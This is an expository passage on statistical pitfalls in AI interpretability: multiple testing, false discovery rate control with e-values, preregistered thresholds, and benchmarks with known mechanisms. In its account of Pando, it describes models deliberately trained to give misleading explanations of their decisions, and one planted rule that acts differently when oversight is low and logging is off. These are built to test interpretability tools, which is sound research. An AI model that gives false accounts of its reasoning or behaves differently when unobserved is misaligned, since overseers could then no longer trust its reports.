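An analyst who looks for a factor in many places is likely to find it somewhere by chance. Suppose the analyst takes a network with random weights, tests 20 activation components at each of 13 depths for a correlation with sentiment, and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a finding. All 260 null hypotheses are true, so the expected number of false positives is $260\times0.05 = 13$. If the tests are independent, the chance of none is $0.95^{260}$, less than two in a million.

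*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that, across 300 film reviews, several components of a random BERT network correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/260\approx0.0002$. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But real effects have to be larger to pass. With 300 sentences, the correction raises the required correlation from about 0.11 to about 0.21. The analyst also has to count every test, including those left out of the paper.

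After correcting the threshold, the analyst still needs the earlier comparison with random networks, because even an untrained network can have a real correlation with sentiment. The correction can also make a test more lenient. In the minimality test, the null hypothesis is that an edge matters, so a stricter threshold makes unnecessary edges harder to detect and lets a large circuit pass more easily.

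Someone who wants a list of candidates for further study can usually tolerate a few errors. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among all findings. If the 13 false positives came with 7 real effects, 65% of the findings would be false. A 10% limit on the false discovery rate means that on average at most one finding in ten is false, which is less strict than allowing a 5% chance of any error.

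Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, applied this idea to language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. The searching model proposes patterns, queries the target model and reports what it finds. Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For five existing search methods, they estimated false discovery rates of about 40% or more, averaged over all tasks. Asking the target about its own behaviour had the highest rate on the text tasks, at 93%.

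Their remedy uses *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, like the money left from a one-dollar bet at fair odds. A large e-value is evidence against the null. One way to get it from a p-value is

$$E = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

With $\kappa=0.5$, a p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5 and a p-value of 0.0001 gives 50. If a second batch of new queries also gives 2.5, the combined evidence is $2.5\times2.5=6.25$.

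To keep the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$, a procedure called eBH sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$k\,E_{(k)} \ge \frac{\bar K}{\alpha},$$

where $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value and $\bar K$ is the maximum number of hypotheses, fixed in advance. It accepts the top $k$ as discoveries. Suppose $\bar K=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ and the largest e-values are 120, 60, 40 and 12. The products are 120, 120, 120 and 48, and the requirement is 100, so the first three count as discoveries. The guarantee holds even when the hypotheses overlap, as patterns in a model's behaviour often do.

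Adding eBH to the existing methods brought their false discovery rates down to roughly 10%, but the methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Part of the loss occurs because the analyst must choose $\bar K$ in advance. If an analyst allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 20, the requirement is five times higher than necessary.

Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep this from biasing the result, its main version shows the searching model only a rough range for the evidence on each hypothesis, never the target's outputs. It also stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once the e-value reaches 50. On the text tasks, DISCO found 7.1 true patterns per run, compared with 4.4 for a similar method with a fixed $\bar K$, and almost none of its findings were false. A simpler rule without the guarantee found 7.9, also with almost no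 false findings, but it let through too many false findings in simulations. DISCO still depends on the searching model to propose the right hypotheses. On the task of finding when image generators draw mirror images correctly, it found about one true pattern per run.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Corrections for multiple tests don't help if the analyst decides what counts as success after seeing the results. Psychologists responded to this problem by registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, did something similar for a small transformer that checks strings of brackets. The explanation under test was an annotated version of the trained network itself, with a role for each part. McCann set four thresholds before the analysis:

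| Comparison of explanation and network | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Difference between output distributions (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 |
| Largest mean squared difference between weights | below 0.001 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of patching a component | above 0.99 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of removing a component | above 0.99 |

The difference in outputs was 1.74 times the limit, so the explanation failed that test. Without a limit set in advance, researchers could easily have called such a small difference a match.

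The other three results show that a fixed threshold can also be meaningless. The explanation matched the network's weights because McCann had built it from those weights. The predicted effects matched the measured ones because the method of prediction is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. McCann acknowledges this and treats these passes as checks of the software. When McCann used the explanation to predict the effects of components in networks from other training runs, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

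McCann also changed the prediction method during the project. The original method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. The change has a good technical justification, because gradients become unreliable near the end of training. But fixing a threshold limits an analyst's freedom only if the measurement method is fixed too.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

An explanation should also help predict what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using 270 small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. In training, every string labelled "true" was properly nested, like (()), and every string labelled "false" had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking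 the nesting or just by counting.

The string ))(( distinguishes the two rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is incorrectly nested. Every network classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, yet the networks disagreed about strings like this one. Most clearly followed one rule or the other. A few single-layer networks judged these strings by their first symbol, although they did not do so with familiar strings.

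The researchers looked for attention heads that keep track of nesting. Nesting is violated wherever more parentheses have closed than opened so far, as at the first three positions of ))((. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Knowing whether a network had these heads helped the researchers predict whether it would do so, even when they already knew settings such as the number of layers.

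Removing the heads showed that some kinds of hierarchical head suppressed the nesting rule, although their presence predicted it. In a second experiment, with 79 language models that turn statements into questions, attention patterns again predicted the rule, but removing the relevant heads did not change how the models handled new sentences. A component can therefore be a reliable sign of a mechanism without being part of it.

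Li, Kaufmann and colleagues argue that prediction is a worthwhile goal in its own right, and it may be enough for someone who wants to know when a model will fail. Testing a claim about a circuit still requires intervention. But intervention results on familiar prompts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones, even for a circuit that passes every test, because the effect of removing a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on new ones.

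In the experiment, the researchers could check how hundreds of similar networks behaved on new strings. Someone studying a single large model can make the same kind of prediction, but has no similar group of models for measuring how often such predictions are right.

### Models built with a known mechanism

Researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know to check whether a test gives the right answer. Shi and colleagues used the two Tracr circuits, which earlier researchers had used as a benchmark for automatic circuit searches. One circuit reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the share of symbols so far that are "x". Both passed all three tests of an ideal circuit.

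This check is limited. The equivalence test can't run on these circuits because they tie with the full model on every input, so Shi and colleagues counted them as passing by design. More importantly, a test that accepted every circuit would also pass this check. A better check would include damaged versions of the true circuits, with some edges missing and others added, and count how many the tests reject.

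In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues planted known rules in a larger model to test tools for reading activations. Each rule is a decision tree that gives a yes-or-no answer from a description with ten fields. In one scenario, the model answers "yes" when asked whether a policy violation has occurred if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The other seven fields, such as the user's trust score, make no difference. Other scenarios concern buying a car and choosing a film.

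The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples per rule and kept only models with more than 95% accuracy. They made 720 models, 20 for each combination of scenario, number of relevant fields (one to four) and type of self-explanation:

- **Faithful:** the model learns to give the true reason after its answer.
- **Absent:** the model learns only to answer.
- **Misleading:** the model answers by the true rule but learns to give reasons from another tree, which uses none of the same fields.

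Controlling the explanations matters because a tool may seem useful only when asking the model would have worked just as well. Let $D$ be the queries and answers that an investigator has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

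The mutual information $I$ measures how much information the tool adds about the answer once everything else is known. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a unit like the bit), the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the exact rule, the tool adds nothing.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 is the investigator. It gets ten random descriptions with the studied model's answers and tries to infer the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other descriptions. In the black-box baseline, GPT-5.1 gets only the ten descriptions and answers. In each tool's trial, it also gets the tool's readings of the studied model on those descriptions. The table gives the percentage of new answers predicted correctly.

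| Information besides the ten pairs | Absent | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were faithful, asking the model worked best. When they were absent or misleading, the only tools that clearly helped were gradients and relevance patching, two related methods that measure how much each field affects the answer. The logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network directly into words, made no real difference, and neither did the sparse autoencoder features. Circuit tracing was slightly worse than no tool in two of the three settings. Zhong and colleagues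 tried several versions of some tools and reported the best of each, which should favour the tools over the baseline.

The gains from the best tools also depend on the baseline. Knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as access to the activations. A simple program with no access to the model's internals, but designed for rules that are decision trees, finds trees that fit the ten pairs and combines their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5, which matches the gradient method and, with misleading explanations, nearly matches relevance patching.

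However, accuracy understates what relevance patching found. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the inferred rules named the relevant fields, using F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous fields. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78.4 and the baseline 61.6. For rules with four fields, the gap was wider, with scores of 56.7 and 34.0, but accuracy was only 60.8% against 57.2%. Predicting the answer requires knowing the thresholds and how the fields combine, as well as which fields matter.

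To explain why most tools failed, the researchers examined the scores each tool gave the fields in the car scenario. Whether a field was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which field was being scored. For example, the tool detected that the model was processing a car's colour whether or not colour affected the decision.

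### From planted to learned mechanisms

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules carry over to ordinary models. They reason that their trees are small, each field has a name, and the rule stays the same, so a tool that can't help here is unlikely to help with something harder. The argument is reasonable for the investigator's task as a whole but weaker for individual tools. The sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools they used already existed for Gemma before fine-tuning added each rule, so these tools may describe what Gemma learned in its original training better than they describe the added rule.

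A tool that succeeds on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one, where the mechanism may involve many more components. The circuits that Tracr compiles passed every test of an ideal circuit, but none of the four published circuits from trained networks passed them all. The published circuits may be wrong, or training may produce mechanisms that no small set of edges can capture. McCann's network suggests that the second explanation is at least possible. A hand-written solution to the bracket task needed three attention heads and 15 neurons. In the trained network, six of the eight heads each had a measurable effect when removed, and all 256 neurons in each feed-forward layer were active.

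Pando avoids part of the problem because its models learned their rules by training on examples. But researchers then know only which fields and thresholds determine the answer, not the circuit that computes it, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the model stores the rule as a tree. Researchers can therefore use Pando to show that a tool identifies the relevant fields, but not that it identifies the components that combine them.
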